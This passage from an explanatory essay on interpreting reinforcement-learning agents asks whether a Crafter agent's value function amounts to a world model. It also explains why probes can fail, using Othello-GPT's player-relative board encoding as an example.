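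The value function probably does more than add bonuses for tools, since replacing an early inventory with a late one lowered its estimate in both early and late scenes in 89.1% of episodes. A full inventory is a sign that few achievements remain. But that experiment changed all the items at once, so it doesn't isolate the pickaxe's effect. The edits may also have had side effects, because the researchers replaced the diamonds with stone, which the agent can also mine, and some edited states may have been unlike any the agent saw in training.

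Even a perfect result on the stricter test would be weak evidence for the dynamics claim. The value function could learn that a diamond and a pickaxe together usually precede a reward without representing that mining removes the diamond from the map and adds it to the inventory. Similarly, an agent rewarded when the ball reaches cell 9 can learn that (8, right) is worth more than (8, left) without representing the next cell.

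Values depend on dynamics, and P-learning shows that enough values can determine the dynamics completely. The Crafter agent has values for only one reward function, in a partly hidden world with some randomness, so its values are consistent with many possible dynamics. Naderi and colleagues have good evidence that the agent learned which conditions lead to reward, but calling this a world model stretches the term, because the full definition requires dynamics.

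### When a decoder finds nothing

A decoder may fail because the agent didn't learn information it needed. This is the most likely explanation when the agent also earns little reward, as did most of the agents in Allchin's study that failed the probe for the automaton's state.

An agent may earn a high reward without needing the information that a decoder looks for. The reward-only agent of Das and colleagues visited objects successfully, but its reward didn't depend on their shape or colour, so there was little reason to expect a decoder to find either. Before training a decoder, researchers can check whether a change in the quantity they want to decode would affect the best action or the value. They can also change the task, for example by rewarding an agent only for visiting red objects. If that agent encodes colour, the earlier failure to decode it was probably due to the original reward.

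The information may also be present in a form the decoder can't read, which may be why Wichers and colleagues could not reliably find future positions in a chess network. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) recounts that linear probes classifying each square as black, white or empty had error rates above 20% across Othello-GPT's layers. Nonlinear probes had error rates as low as 1.7–4.6% in the deeper layers, which suggested that the network stored the board in a nonlinear form.

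A later analysis found a simpler explanation for why the original linear probes failed. Othello-GPT predicts both players' moves, and it represents each piece as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. The same pattern of activations therefore means "black" on one move and "white" on the next, so a linear probe trained on all moves can't use it to identify the colour. Linear probes trained separately on black's turns and white's turns were almost perfect.

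A more flexible decoder or a better target can solve that problem. Neither helps if the agent's knowledge of the dynamics is only in its weights, as with the rule for moving boxes that Taufeeque and colleagues found in their Sokoban agent.
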